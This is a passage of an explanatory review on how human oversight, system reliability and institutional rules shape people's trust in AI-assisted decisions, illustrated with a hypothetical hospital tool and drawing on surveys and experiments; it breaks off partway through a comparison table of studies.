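# How human oversight and system reliability shape trust in AI-assisted decisions

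## What trust, reliability and oversight mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now help people decide which treatment a patient receives, whether a claimant qualifies for a benefit and which applicants reach a job interview. Some organisations act on the system's output directly, while others have a member of staff check it first. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, for example, requires human oversight for systems in areas that the Act classes as high-risk, such as health care, hiring and law enforcement. Supporters of human checks hope that they will reduce errors and make people more willing to accept AI, but an organisation can achieve one of these effects without the other.

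*Human oversight of AI*, an In-Mind article for general readers by Markus Langer and colleagues, gives the example of two short-staffed hospitals in the same town that use an AI tool called DocBot to draw up treatment plans. AutoMedica applies the plans directly, while doctors at BetterTogether review them and change them where they see reason to.

If a patient prefers BetterTogether, it is not obvious what she is trusting. She may expect the doctor to catch DocBot's mistakes, be able to explain the plan, listen to her objections, or answer for the plan if it goes wrong, all of which the article lists as possible reasons. Or she may have no particular view of the doctor and instead trust the hospital or the rules it has to follow. Some of her beliefs could be false without her ever finding out, since the doctor may not understand how DocBot reached its plan or may lack the authority to change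 it. And if DocBot gets 90 per cent of cases right and doctors 80 per cent, as the article supposes, the doctor's review might not improve the plans at all.

### Trust and its grounds

Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions. The person trusting expects the other party to do something that matters to her, whether or not she can monitor or control that party. Trust in this sense is the willingness to take a risk, which is distinct from actually taking it. She must have something to lose, so a patient who could verify every line of her treatment plan would have little need for trust.

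Trustworthiness consists of the qualities that would justify trusting someone or something, even if nobody does. Mayer and colleagues named three such qualities (ability, benevolence and integrity) and argued that each can vary independently of the others. A kind doctor, for example, may be incompetent. People's trust, however, depends on how they perceive these qualities, and their perceptions can be wrong.

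Mayer and colleagues also limited their definition to parties the truster sees as having a will of their own. A treatment-planning program does not clearly qualify. *Trust in automation*, Lee and See's 2004 review of research on how people use automated equipment, removed this restriction. Lee and See described trust as an attitude of expecting an agent, human or machine, to help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they are vulnerable. They used three other grounds for trusting automation and matched each to a ground for trusting people.

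| Ground for trusting a person | Example at BetterTogether | Counterpart for automation | Example with DocBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ability:** skill in the relevant domain | The doctor knows the disease well enough to spot a wrong dose | **Performance:** what the system does now and has done before | Most of DocBot's earlier plans suited the patients who received them |
| **Integrity:** keeping to principles that the truster accepts | The doctor reads each plan before signing it, as the hospital promises | **Process:** how the system works, and whether its method suits the situation | DocBot takes account of drug interactions and kidney function |
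| **Benevolence:** wanting the truster's good, apart from any profit | The doctor wants this patient to recover | **Purpose:** why developers built the system, and whether its use fits that intent | The developer built DocBot to choose treatments, and the hospital does not use it to ration them |

The match is looser in the bottom row than in the top one because DocBot, unlike a doctor, can't wish a patient well. A patient who considers DocBot's purpose is considering the intentions of the people who designed it and the hospital that bought it. Even with AutoMedica, where no doctor reviews the plans, part of what looks like trust in software is trust in people and institutions.

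The grounds for trust also differ in how easily a newcomer can judge them. Mayer and colleagues expected integrity to matter most early in a relationship, because a person can learn about it from third parties, and benevolence to matter more as the two sides get to know each other. A patient who meets the reviewing doctor once, for ten minutes, has little evidence of the doctor's benevolence.

### Reliability and calibrated trust

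A system's reliability is how consistently it gives correct output on the cases it handles in use, regardless of anyone's opinion of it. The output must be correct as well as consistent, since a program that makes the same dosing error every time is perfectly predictable but not reliable. Mayer and colleagues made a similar point about people. Employees can easily predict how a manager will react if he always punishes the bearer of bad news, so they will not risk bringing him any.

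The words "in use" matter too. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), warned against assuming that systems will only be used in the conditions their designers had in mind. A self-driving car may depend on clear road markings and then reach a road where they are missing or damaged. DocBot could do well with patients who resemble those in its training data and badly on a ward where most people have several illnesses. The developer's overall accuracy figure would not show this difference.

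Calibrated trust rises and falls with how well a system performs. Lee and See called trust that exceeds what the automation can do "overtrust", which can lead people to use a system where they should not. They called trust that falls short "distrust", which can lead people to reject a system that would have helped. Trust can also be right on average but respond too little to changes in performance, which they called poor resolution. This would happen if DocBot improved greatly and the doctors' trust barely moved. They used "specificity" for how closely trust follows particular functions and moments. A doctor who accepts DocBot's antibiotic plans but checks its cancer plans line by line, because she knows it is weaker there, has more specific trust than a colleague with one opinion of the whole program.

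People can overtrust the human reviewer as well as the software. The EDPS noted that both the organisations deploying a system and the people it affects may wrongly assume that human operators will detect any anomaly. BetterTogether's managers could then spend less on testing DocBot because doctors check the plans, while the doctors check less closely because they assume the managers tested DocBot.

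### Who does the trusting

The patient is the decision subject, the person the decision is about. She has the most at stake and usually the least evidence: one plan, a conversation and whatever she has heard about the hospital. She may not even know that software had a part in her treatment. The EDPS raised this problem for automated decisions generally. Mayer and colleagues argued that when people lack information about a particular party, they rely on their general propensity to trust others. Two patients with the same plan from the same doctor may therefore start with very different levels of trust.

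The doctor who uses DocBot sees many of its plans and can learn where it tends to fail, if she also hears how her patients fared. She can also compare its advice with her own judgement, which the patient usually cannot do.

Members of the public may never encounter DocBot. They form a view of it from media coverage, political debate and their experience of institutions. In *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, a review of 251 studies of public attitudes, Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025) pointed out that trust in diagnostic AI may come from trust in the health system as well as from the tool's perceived accuracy. Lee and See described a similar process in professions, where people trust an engineer they have never met because of the education and regulation behind the role.

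Since these groups see different evidence, their trust can move in opposite directions. If an update made DocBot worse at recognising rare diseases, BetterTogether's doctors would begin to find errors and trust it less. Their patients would see only the corrected plans and an attentive doctor, and might trust the hospital more than before. A news story about a failure at another hospital could have the reverse effect, alarming the public while doctors who have long received good plans from DocBot keep relying on it. A claim that trust in medical AI has risen or fallen is therefore incomplete unless it specifies whose trust changed, and in what.

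### What counts as human oversight

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or legal provisions call for it. They may correct a single treatment plan, halt the system, pass a case to someone more senior or send the model back for retraining.

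Because this definition requires oversight to be deliberate, a nurse who happens to notice a strange dose is not overseeing DocBot unless the hospital has given her that role and prepared her for it. Gaube and colleagues described oversight as work that organisations often distribute across layers, from correcting single outputs to enforcing regulations. One person can also be both a user and an overseer, as when a radiologist who reads scans with an AI tool overrides its errors and reports a pattern of them.

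Gaube and colleagues judged the effectiveness of oversight by whether it makes harms less likely and less severe. The EDPS used a similar standard, and called human involvement "meaningful" only if it improves decisions and is more than a formality. Neither standard includes whether patients feel reassured, so a hospital's oversight could reassure them and still fail both.

### In, on and over the loop

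People often describe human involvement by its position relative to a "loop", and they use the terms loosely. The glossary entry *What is Human-in-the-Loop?*, from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), covers people who give guidance, correct errors or make the final decision. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) proposes a stricter distinction based on what happens if the person does nothing.

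A person is in the loop if no decision can take effect without her. She is on the loop if the system produces decisions by default and she can stop or change them. Baum and Laux compared the person in the loop to a gate and the person on the loop to a switch. BetterTogether could work either way. The hospital pharmacy might refuse to fill any prescription until a doctor approves the plan, which puts the doctor in the loop even if she approves without reading. Or the plan might go to the pharmacy after an hour unless a doctor blocks it, which puts her on the loop. On a day when she has no time, treatment would wait under the approval rule, but unreviewed plans would go out under the blocking rule.

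Timing determines what someone on the loop can still prevent. Baum and Laux measure it by whether she can intervene before a decision takes effect, not by the clock. A doctor who reviews a day's plans in the evening, before any of them takes effect, can still protect each of those patients. When a car brakes by itself in an emergency, nobody has time to intervene, however closely they watch.

The definition of "over the loop" is less settled. It suits people who govern the conditions under which the system makes decisions but don't intervene in individual ones. At BetterTogether this could be a committee that bars DocBot from planning children's treatment, or a safety officer who studies a month of records and has the software adjusted. Baum and Laux classed such work as further forms of being on the loop, anticipatory when people set limits in advance and asynchronous when they review decisions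 afterwards. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) likewise extends the loop beyond real-time control to design, deployment and governance. The safety officer's review comes too late to help the patients whose plans she is reading, though it can help later ones.

Baum and Laux argued that oversight in the legal sense requires a person outside the default process who is prepared to correct it and has the ability, information and authority to do so. On this view, being in or on the loop is not enough by itself, and a compulsory signature shows only that the process cannot continue without it. A doctor who has to sign can also be an overseer, but she is then checking a process she is part of, and Baum and Laux treated this double role as a problem that designers have to solve.

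### Why stated trust and reliance can disagree

Reliance is the behaviour of following a system's advice, accepting its output or handing it a task. A researcher can ask a doctor on a questionnaire how far she trusts DocBot and separately record how often she leaves its plans unchanged, but the two measures may not agree. In Lee and See's account, beliefs about a system shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to reliance only if circumstances allow. Workload, lack of time, the effort of using the system and confidence in one's own skill can interfere.

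A doctor at BetterTogether may give DocBot a low trust score and still accept its plans at the end of a long shift with a full waiting room. Her colleague may give it a high score and still write his own plans because he trusts himself more. The EDPS noted that people may also hesitate to override a system because they fear the consequences if its recommendation later proves correct. Patients often have even less freedom to act on their attitudes. Mayer and colleagues observed that people may cooperate without trust when they lack alternatives. If AutoMedica had the only emergency department in town, its admission figures would be poor evidence that patients trusted it.

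Some definitions blur the difference between trusting AI and accepting it. In *Trust in AI*, Afroogh, Akbari and colleagues (2024) described trust as a willingness to accept AI, believe its suggestions, share tasks with it and support it. A doctor who accepts an AI's plans but doubts them would count as trusting it on one part of this definition and distrusting it on another. Biały and colleagues avoided this problem by defining acceptance separately, as a willingness to use AI that trust may influence.

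The two measures can also be about different things. A questionnaire may cover AI in medicine generally, while a doctor's decision is about one plan for a patient she has examined. She can be wary of medical AI and still have good reason to sign that plan.

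## Whether people trust the model or the whole arrangement

A patient may trust one of DocBot's plans because they trust the software, the hospital or the rules the hospital must follow. Researchers have argued for each as the main basis of trust in AI. A hospital that wants its patients' trust needs to know which matters most, since it could spend the same money on a more accurate model, longer appointments or an outside inspection.

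### Three accounts of what people trust

Knowles, Richards and Kroeger (2022), in *The Many Facets of Trust in AI*, sorted publications by who does the trusting and what they trust, and found that the object of trust was usually the technology itself. On this performance account, people judge how well a system works and revise that judgment as the system succeeds or fails. The account fits BetterTogether's doctors best because they see DocBot's plans every day.

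Many researchers have tried to raise trust by explaining a model's output, on the assumption that people who understand a model can judge it better. Duenser and Douglas (2023), in *Who to Trust, How and Why*, reviewed 172 papers that discussed trust in connection with principles of AI ethics. Of these, 108 dealt with transparency and explainability, and many assumed that explanations would build trust. Where there were experimental results, they left it unclear when explanations built trust and for whom.

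Duenser and Douglas treated AI as one part of a larger system of people, laws, technologies and institutions, a view that can be called the organisation account. Someone affected by a decision has to depend on the AI, the person using it and the company supplying it. A doctor may therefore consider a diagnostic tool trustworthy while her patient does not.

They also drew on research into "trust transfer", in which a person who trusts one party extends that trust to another she associates with it. People often know little about an AI system but are familiar with the company behind it. A patient whom BetterTogether has treated well for years may accept DocBot for that reason alone, and distrust can spread in the same way. A complaint that nobody can explain how DocBot reaches its plans may seem technical, but it can be about the people at the developer or the hospital who decided that an unexplained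 plan was good enough.

Knowles and Richards (2021) argued in *The Sanction of Authority* that members of the public cannot separately judge every AI system that affects them. In their view, public trust depends on whether a working system of regulation makes organisations develop and use AI responsibly.

### How enforced rules could stand in for inspection

Knowles and Richards started from the fact that most people never choose AI. A patient at AutoMedica did not choose DocBot and may not know that the hospital uses it. Her distrust therefore puts little commercial pressure on the developer to improve the product.

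They then applied Mayer and colleagues' model of trust, in which a person forms a belief about another party, becomes willing to take a risk and then takes it. The patient lacks the expertise to form a sound belief about DocBot, and she can't learn from experience if she doesn't know when she is dealing with it. To be willing to take a risk, she would have to understand the risks. The last step assumes that she can refuse, but often she can't.

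People face the same problem outside AI, because modern societies are too complex for anyone to check everybody they depend on. Knowles and Richards argued that people instead trust that the system has ways to keep its members in line. They described such systems using three dimensions from the sociologist Anthony Giddens. "Signification" covers the symbols that help people recognise what they are dealing with, such as a doctor's white coat. "Legitimation" covers the norms that members should follow, which sanctions reinforce. "Domination" covers power over people and material resources. A hospital inspectorate, for example, would need a recognisable standard for safe software, norms that hospitals accept and the power to have a program switched off.

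The public also has to see these structures working. Someone who cannot inspect DocBot can still notice whether a hospital faces consequences for breaking the rules. Knowles and Richards argued that the rules lose their legitimacy if it doesn't. If a regulator withdraws a dangerous program and explains why, people have a sign that somebody competent is checking the others.

Knowles and Richards used the term "facework" for conduct by which an institution's representatives show that its rules have force. A company can do this by drawing attention to how strict its certification was. Hiding failures or issuing its own certificate has the opposite effect. Knowles and Richards thought that explaining a model's inner workings to the public would also erode trust, because it implies that each person has to judge the model themselves. They wanted developers to write documentation for expert auditors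 instead, whose decisions would build up into something like case law.

They used "institution" to mean the whole system that sets rules for organisations and enforces them, and they warned against confusing it with the organisations that make or use AI. A company's good behaviour may depend on its current managers or its concern for its reputation, so a patient who trusts the company has reason to worry when the managers leave. She doesn't need to know who the managers are if she trusts the enforcement of the rules.

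People can even come to trust a company less as they trust the rules more. Duenser and Douglas pointed out that people who know a control system exists may credit it for a party's good behaviour and think less of the party's own character. Strict inspections could thus make patients more willing to accept treatment at AutoMedica while lowering their opinion of its management.

Knowles and Richards built their argument from sociological theory and did not test it on the public. Visible enforcement might also reduce trust, since a patient who reads that a regulator fined three hospitals over their AI may conclude that hospitals are careless. Knowles and Richards partly anticipated this and advised institutions to publicise good uses of AI as well as the removal of harmful ones.

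### Whether anyone can trust a machine

Some critics reject the performance account for a more basic reason: they hold that people can rely on a machine but not trust it, because trust involves the possibility of betrayal. A doctor who promises to read a plan and then signs it unread has let her patient down morally, whereas DocBot has malfunctioned if it gets a dose wrong. In *Beyond Abstract Compliance*, Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell (2026) made the related argument that trust presupposes expectations about the other party's motives, character and responsibilities. They warned that calling an artefact trustworthy can obscure the moral responsibility of the people and institutions behind it.

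Duenser and Douglas answered the objection with what they called the "duality of trust", in which people rely on the technology and trust its supplier. They shared the worry about responsibility. They argued that an AI system may cause a bad decision, but its developers are ethically responsible for it. If people came to see the system as a moral agent, developers could more easily deny that responsibility.

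Much of this disagreement is about the word "trust". A patient can trust DocBot under Lee and See's definition, but not under one that requires the trusted party to be capable of betrayal. Choosing a definition doesn't settle what makes people more or less willing to depend on AI, though. A doctor who has seen DocBot produce good plans for a year may depend on it more readily than before, whether or not she calls that trust.

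The objection also applies to the rules account, because a regulatory system, like DocBot, is not a person. Knowles and Richards could reply that people meet an institution through its representatives, such as an inspector who explains why she closed a ward. A strict critic would then say that the public trusts the inspectors but only relies on the procedures. Definitions alone cannot settle which of the three accounts is right, so choosing between them requires evidence about what happens when circumstances change.

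### What each account predicts

The accounts give different answers when one part of the arrangement changes and the rest stays the same.

| What changes | Performance account | Organisation account | Rules account |
|---|---|---|---|
| DocBot makes half as many errors, and patients learn of it | Trust rises | Little change | Little change |
| A company that patients distrust buys the hospital but keeps DocBot, the doctors and the procedures | Little change | Trust falls | Little change if the same regulator still has power over the hospital |
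| A regulator begins to audit medical AI and publicly bans a rival program, while DocBot passes | Little change, unless patients take the pass as news about accuracy | Little change | Trust rises |

On the arrangement view, all three changes can affect trust because people respond to the combination. Knowles and Richards gave a reason this could be sensible. If a human reliably corrects for a biased model, the person receiving the decision may be dealing with a trustworthy system that contains an untrustworthy component. The reverse can also happen, as when a hospital uses an excellent model badly.

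The first row is harder to test on patients than on doctors, because doctors see some of DocBot's errors themselves. A patient usually learns DocBot's error rate from the hospital, the developer or a regulator, so she has to trust one of them before the error rate can affect her trust in the software.

### What experiments and interviews show

To test the second row, a researcher could show people identical recommendations from the same software and change only the name of the organisation using it. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) describes a similar experiment by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues, which varied what participants were told about their partner. Participants played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by exploiting the other although both do better if they cooperate. Each played with a person or a bot, and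 the researchers told them, truthfully or falsely, which it was. Bots were better than people at getting their partners to cooperate, but they lost this advantage when participants learned they were playing with a bot.

A pure performance account does not easily explain this result, because participants' beliefs about their partner changed how they responded to it. But the result is only indirect evidence for the organisation account. The label distinguished humans from machines, whereas a patient comparing two hospitals knows that both use DocBot. A player may also cooperate for strategic reasons without trusting anyone.

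*Trust in AI-assisted Decision Making* (Vereschak, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with seven people who develop or manage AI systems and seven who had been subject to AI-assisted decisions. In the second group, five had applied for jobs, one for a loan and one for access to services. Vereschak and colleagues concluded that relationships with other people influenced trust in AI more strongly than the system's features did.

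The practitioners talked mostly about users' trust in the team building a system. One said this trust forms before the system exists, while the team and its future users are designing it together. Another expected users to trust an AI system more after hearing that most of its 10,000 users had found its feedback interesting. Among the decision subjects, one job applicant said trust in a system went together with trust in those who use it, and wanted employers at least to disclose that they were using one. Another thought people trusted Tesla's products because they liked Elon Musk, even if the products did not benefit them in the end.

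The interviewees' views on certification are the most useful evidence on the rules account. Most of those who discussed certification thought it would increase trust, but five of the seven decision subjects stressed that it mattered who issued the certificate. If so, a certificate from an unknown or distrusted body would do little to increase trust, even if the audit was rigorous. One practitioner doubted that certification would build trust at all, and one applicant pointed out that it offers no guarantee if somebody hacks the system.

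These interviews show that people do raise the considerations described in the organisation and rules accounts, but they can't show how much each one counts. Vereschak et al. recruited some participants through friends and colleagues, and at least four of the seven decision subjects had a background in computing or engineering. Both groups also said that the AI's performance and errors influenced their trust. The researchers left these factors out of their detailed analysis because the groups agreed about them, so the paper has the least detail on the factor that is most important in the performance account.

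### What polls can and cannot compare

The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less* reported a 2026 survey in which Quinnipiac University interviewed 1,397 American adults by phone. Only 21 per cent trusted AI-generated information most of the time or almost always, almost the same share as in April 2025, while the share using AI for research rose from 37 to 51 per cent. Five per cent thought that organisations representing their interests were driving AI development, and 47 per cent said this was not the case.

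Duenser and Douglas offered several explanations for why people use technology from companies they distrust. People may dislike a company's values but have good evidence that its product works, or they may trust the regulations the company must follow. They may also have no choice, for instance because their employer requires it. The Quinnipiac figures are consistent with all of these explanations, and they do not show whether a low opinion of the makers causes low trust in the output.

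Quinnipiac also asked who should evaluate a medical scan if AI had proved more accurate. 81 per cent wanted both AI and a doctor, 14 per cent wanted only a human and 3 per cent wanted AI alone. If trust depended only on whether AI or a doctor performed better, far more people should have chosen AI alone. But some respondents may have chosen both because they assumed that a doctor and an AI together would be more accurate than either alone, which would still be a judgement about performance.

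Young Americans viewed AI executives even less favourably. Financial Express' *70% young Americans distrust AI’s biggest names* reported a CNBC and Generation Lab survey in which 1,088 people aged 18 to 34 said whether they trusted nine technology leaders to act responsibly on AI. Distrust ranged from 65 per cent for Satya Nadella of Microsoft to 81 per cent for Alex Karp of Palantir.

Two news reports from 2026 do not establish that people trust AI's makers less than AI itself. The full headline of Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?* (2026) described the makers as "Even less trusted". bb.lv's *ИИ не завоевал доверия людей, а его создатели — тем более* (2026), a Russian-language report published on the same day, put the executives' ratings next to a Pew Research Center finding that 52 per cent of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. However,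 concern about a technology differs from distrust of it, and the executives' ratings came only from younger adults.

The apparent gap disappears when a different question about AI is used. In Quinnipiac's poll, 76 per cent of adults trusted AI information only sometimes or hardly ever, well within the range of distrust for the executives. Wilkins (2026), in *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately*, also acknowledged that the differently worded questions in the CNBC survey made a direct comparison difficult. A fair comparison would require asking the same people, on the same scale, whether they trust a system to give correct output, its developer to disclose faults and a regulator to act on them.

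Changes in public attitudes over time are a little more informative. According to IPS Journal's *Tech's own goal*, the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37 per cent in 2021 to 52 per cent in 2023. It was again 52 per cent in the 2026 survey that bb.lv reported, although AI systems had become much more capable by then. This is only weak evidence against the idea that public attitudes follow performance, because better AI can also give people more reason to worry about their jobs.

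The polls also show broad demand for outside control. In the CNBC survey, 40 per cent wanted the federal government to set the rules for AI, 36 per cent preferred an independent expert body and only 8 per cent wanted no regulation. In a Verian survey for the European Commission, which bb.lv also reported, 84 per cent of Europeans wanted careful regulation of AI and robots, while 62 per cent viewed AI at work favourably. Knowles and Richards would expect people to want safeguards even for technology they like. Under their theory, trust should also rise once people see the safeguards working. Surveys can show this only if researchers ask before and after a regulator acts.

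Vaccines offer a longer record of trust in a technology that most people cannot evaluate. The share of Americans who considered vaccination extremely important fell from 64 per cent in 2001 to 40 per cent in 2024. A commentary in IPS Journal attributed the decline in vaccine confidence less to new scientific evidence than to falling trust in institutions, information sources and governance. If that is correct, trust can fall even when the product has not got worse. But the example does not show whether trust depends on the organisations or on the rules that govern them, because many vaccine sceptics believe both that drug companies put profit before safety and that industry has captured the regulators.

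Knowles and colleagues cited research on users of systems such as Bitcoin who preferred the authority of an algorithm because they considered conventional institutions untrustworthy. On the rules account, distrust of institutions should instead make people warier of the technology. A defender of the arrangement view could reply that Bitcoin users trust a different arrangement, made up of code and the people who maintain it. But if the view can be defended this way, critics may reasonably ask whether any result could prove it wrong.

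### What would count against the arrangement view

The objection is fair if researchers decide what belongs to the arrangement only after seeing the results, because they could then attribute a rise in trust to the hospital and a fall to the regulator. In *The Value of Measuring Trust in AI*, Benk, Tolmeijer and colleagues (2022) proposed a procedure that makes this harder. Researchers first list the AI system, the people involved, their roles and the rules they follow. They then define which interactions matter, measure trust in each at several points and combine the results.

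Their example is an orthopaedic clinic that uses AI to find small fractures on X-rays. The relevant interactions include a doctor discussing an image with a patient, and data scientists checking a batch of the system's results with clinicians. If the clinic were going to make those checks stricter, a researcher who had listed the interactions would have to predict whose trust would change and in what.

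Even with this procedure, a researcher could still rescue a failed prediction by choosing how much weight to give each interaction after seeing the data, so that the total came out as she wished. Benk and colleagues also doubted whether trust scores mean much by themselves, since nobody knows whether moving from 4 to 5 on a seven-point scale is the same change as moving from 5 to 6. They suggested instead studying things that may make trust possible, such as whether people find an explanation useful, without first trying to quantify trust.

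If the parts and their weights are fixed in advance, several results would count against the arrangement view. Suppose researchers kept DocBot's plans identical but varied the hospital's name, the doctor's power to change a plan, and the penalties for harm. If patients noticed these differences and their trust did not change, but it changed readily with DocBot's error rate, the performance account would be right about those patients.

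The arrangement view also requires the hospital's name to keep some of its effect on trust after patients receive credible figures on DocBot's accuracy, for example because they expect a good hospital to listen to objections or correct mistakes. If the effect disappeared, patients would have been using the hospital's reputation only as a clue to how well DocBot works.

A third possibility is that people's ratings of the software, the hospital and the regulator always rise and fall together, even when only one of the three has changed. Respondents would then probably be expressing a single general attitude to AI, and knowing about the arrangement would not help a researcher predict their trust.

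## How adding a human reviewer changes trust

In polls, most people say they want a human to check an AI system's decisions. Experiments have had less consistent results. In some, participants viewed a decision more favorably when a human was involved, while in others the reviewer made no measurable difference.

### What people say they want

Pew Research Center's *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (2026) surveyed 3,488 American adults in June 2026 about eight health-care tasks. Respondents could accept AI doing a task on its own, accept it only with a final human review, or reject AI for that task. Five of the tasks show the range of answers.

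| Task | AI alone (%) | AI with a final human review (%) | No AI (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling an appointment | 29 | 44 | 18 |
| Translating for a patient | 26 | 52 | 12 |
| Analysing medical scans | 6 | 60 | 26 |
| Making a diagnosis | 3 | 47 | 41 |
| Deciding an insurance claim | 5 | 38 | 46 |

In Pew's survey, about 40 per cent of people open to AI at all would let it schedule appointments without a human review, but only 9 per cent would let it analyse scans without one. For insurance claims, more respondents rejected AI altogether than would accept it with a review. They may have been thinking of who would employ the reviewer, since an insurer's clerk has less obvious reason than a hospital doctor to side with the patient, but Pew did not ask about this.

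Being open to AI also doesn't mean being comfortable with it. When Pew asked respondents about AI in their own care, for tasks like diagnosis and treatment, 60 per cent were uncomfortable and 30 per cent were comfortable. Half of all respondents were open to AI making a diagnosis in some form, so at least 10 per cent must have been both open to it and uncomfortable.

People give similar answers about decisions outside medicine. According to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, fewer than one in ten of 5,154 American adults surveyed in July 2026 would accept an unsupervised AI decision about who gets a job, a loan, a college place, parole or faster access to treatment. For each of these decisions, 45 to 54 per cent wanted AI to play no part. About a third would let AI assist with hiring and a quarter with parole, if it did not make the final decision.

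In a 2026 Johns Hopkins University poll of 2,122 American adults, more than 73 per cent wanted a legal right to deal with a real person in medicine, court, schools and benefits offices, according to Newswav's *Hate talking to AI customer support*. Support crossed party lines and included people who use AI daily. But such a right would not guarantee human review of every decision, because a benefits office could satisfy it by staffing a telephone line and still let software decide each claim.

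These polls give respondents few details about the reviewer. Someone who wants "a final review" of a scan may picture a radiologist studying it for ten minutes, when the hospital has allotted thirty seconds. Respondents also give up nothing by asking for a review, so they have little reason to refuse it.

### Experiments with and without a reviewer

A vignette experiment can isolate the reviewer's effect on trust. Researchers write versions of a short description of a decision that differ in one detail, such as whether a human checks the decision, and randomly assign participants to the versions. If average trust ratings differ by more than chance would explain, the changed detail is the likely cause.

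*The Importance of the Assurance That "Humans Are Still in the Decision Loop"* (2021), by Naomi Aoki of the University of Tokyo, describes an online experiment on the use of AI to draw up nursing-care plans. Participants trusted the combination of human and AI significantly more when they were assured that humans remained in the decision loop.

Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, found no such benefit. They showed 267 people a fictional process for approving a loan for either a holiday or a home. They varied whether the description included an explanation, human oversight and a right to contest the decision. Explanations improved ratings of how fairly the process informed applicants, and the right to contest improved ratings of the procedure's fairness. They found no evidence that human oversight affected either rating.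 An exploratory analysis suggested that oversight could make the process seem less consistent and more biased.

An earlier experiment by Wang and colleagues also found no evidence that people considered a supervised algorithm fairer than a fully automated one. Neither result proves that reviewers have no effect. A study of 267 people that varies four things at once can easily miss a small effect.

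Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) returned to the question with a different decision in *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*. They first interviewed 21 people who rented out their homes to holidaymakers and so could be suspected of renting illegally. The interviewees' judgements depended on who made the decision, the type of model and where its data came from.

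The researchers then ran a preregistered study of 223 people, recording their plans publicly before collecting data. They varied these three features in a city's system for finding illegal rentals: whether it was fully automated or a hybrid of human and AI, whether its model followed fixed rules or worked with probabilities, and whether its data were public. Participants rated the hybrid higher on ability and benevolence, two of the three grounds for trust in Mayer and colleagues' model. A further exploratory analysis suggested that they also rated it higher on integrity, the third. The type of model and the source of the data had no clear effects of their own.

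In a 2021 experiment by Nagtegaal, public employees judged the fairness of decisions that managers made about them. In the hybrid version, a human evaluated the AI's output before deciding. For simple decisions, this could improve how fair employees found the procedure. For complex decisions, employees preferred the hybrid to a purely human decision only when they saw the two side by side, not when each employee saw just one.

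This last detail may explain part of the gap between polls and experiments. Poll respondents see "AI alone" next to "AI with human review", which draws attention to the difference. A patient at BetterTogether sees only the arrangement BetterTogether uses. If she reacts like Nagtegaal's participants, the reviewer may matter less to her than it would if she were answering a poll.

### When the alternative is a doctor working alone

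A hospital that starts to use AI usually has doctors already, so for its patients, the AI is added to a human decision. They may compare doctors using AI with doctors deciding alone, instead of with full automation.

In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) made both comparisons in two preregistered experiments with 2,280 participants in total. Everyone read the same four exchanges about giving up smoking, colonoscopy, agoraphobia and acid reflux. One group was told that a doctor had written the answers, another that an AI chatbot had, and a third that a doctor had revised and supplemented the chatbot's answers. Only the third group was told the truth, since ChatGPT had drafted all the answers and a physician had edited and checked them.

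In the first experiment, participants rated the doctor's advice as more reliable than the chatbot's by 0.28 standard deviations. This is a small difference. If one person were picked at random from each group, the one who believed a doctor wrote the advice would give the higher rating about 58 per cent of the time. The doctor's advice was also rated more reliable than the jointly written advice, by 0.29 standard deviations. Ratings of the chatbot's advice and the jointly written advice did not differ significantly, so the doctor's revision had not restored the lost confidence. Empathy ratings followed the same pattern.

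The second experiment used a sample representative of the British population by age, gender and ethnicity, and produced the same pattern. It also measured willingness to follow the advice, which was at least 0.31 standard deviations lower when people believed AI was involved. But when Reis and colleagues offered participants a link to the (fictitious) platform behind the advice, the label had no significant effect on how many saved it. The share was 19.3 per cent among people who thought the platform used doctors, 18.5 per cent among those who thought it used AI and 22.9 per cent among those who thought it used both. Saving a link is a much smaller commitment than following medical advice, so this is only weak evidence that people would use a service they rate poorly.

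People can trust a doctor less for using AI, even for administrative work. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 experiment, 1,276 adults rated a physician whose description either did not mention AI or said the physician used it for administration, diagnosis or treatment. Average trustworthiness was 3.88 points when AI was not mentioned, 3.66 with administrative AI and 3.62 with diagnostic AI. People were also less willing to make an appointment with a physician who used AI for any of the three purposes, and the three uses did not differ significantly from one another.

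In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, Schaffernak (2026) found that how the doctor used AI did affect trust. In the first of two preregistered experiments, 489 people in Germany imagined visiting an eye doctor. In one version the AI highlighted features in retinal images, and in another it also suggested a diagnosis, but the doctor always made the final decision. Trust in the decision averaged 5.37 out of 7 with highlighting alone and 5.00 with a suggested diagnosis. Willingness to follow the advice did not differ significantly, so here too the effect on trust was clearer than on intended behaviour.

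A second experiment with 570 people varied when the doctor looked at the AI's output. A suggested diagnosis again lowered trust compared with highlighting if the doctor saw it together with the patient's images, but not if the doctor assessed the images independently first. The same doctor made the final decision in both cases, so the presence of a human cannot explain the difference.

### Whether the reviewer's role explains the conflict

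These studies may disagree partly because the human's role differed. A person can supervise the AI's decisions, or make the decision using the AI as one source of advice. The results differ fairly consistently between these two roles. Yurrita and colleagues pointed out that the two null results on fairness came from experiments with supervisors.

| Study | What the human did | Compared with | Result |
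|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Supervised every algorithmic decision | Full automation | No significant difference in fairness |
| Yurrita and colleagues, loans | Supervised cases in which the AI had low confidence | Full automation | No evidence of a difference in fairness |
| Reis and colleagues | Revised and supplemented a chatbot's answers | Chatbot alone | No significant difference in reliability or empathy |
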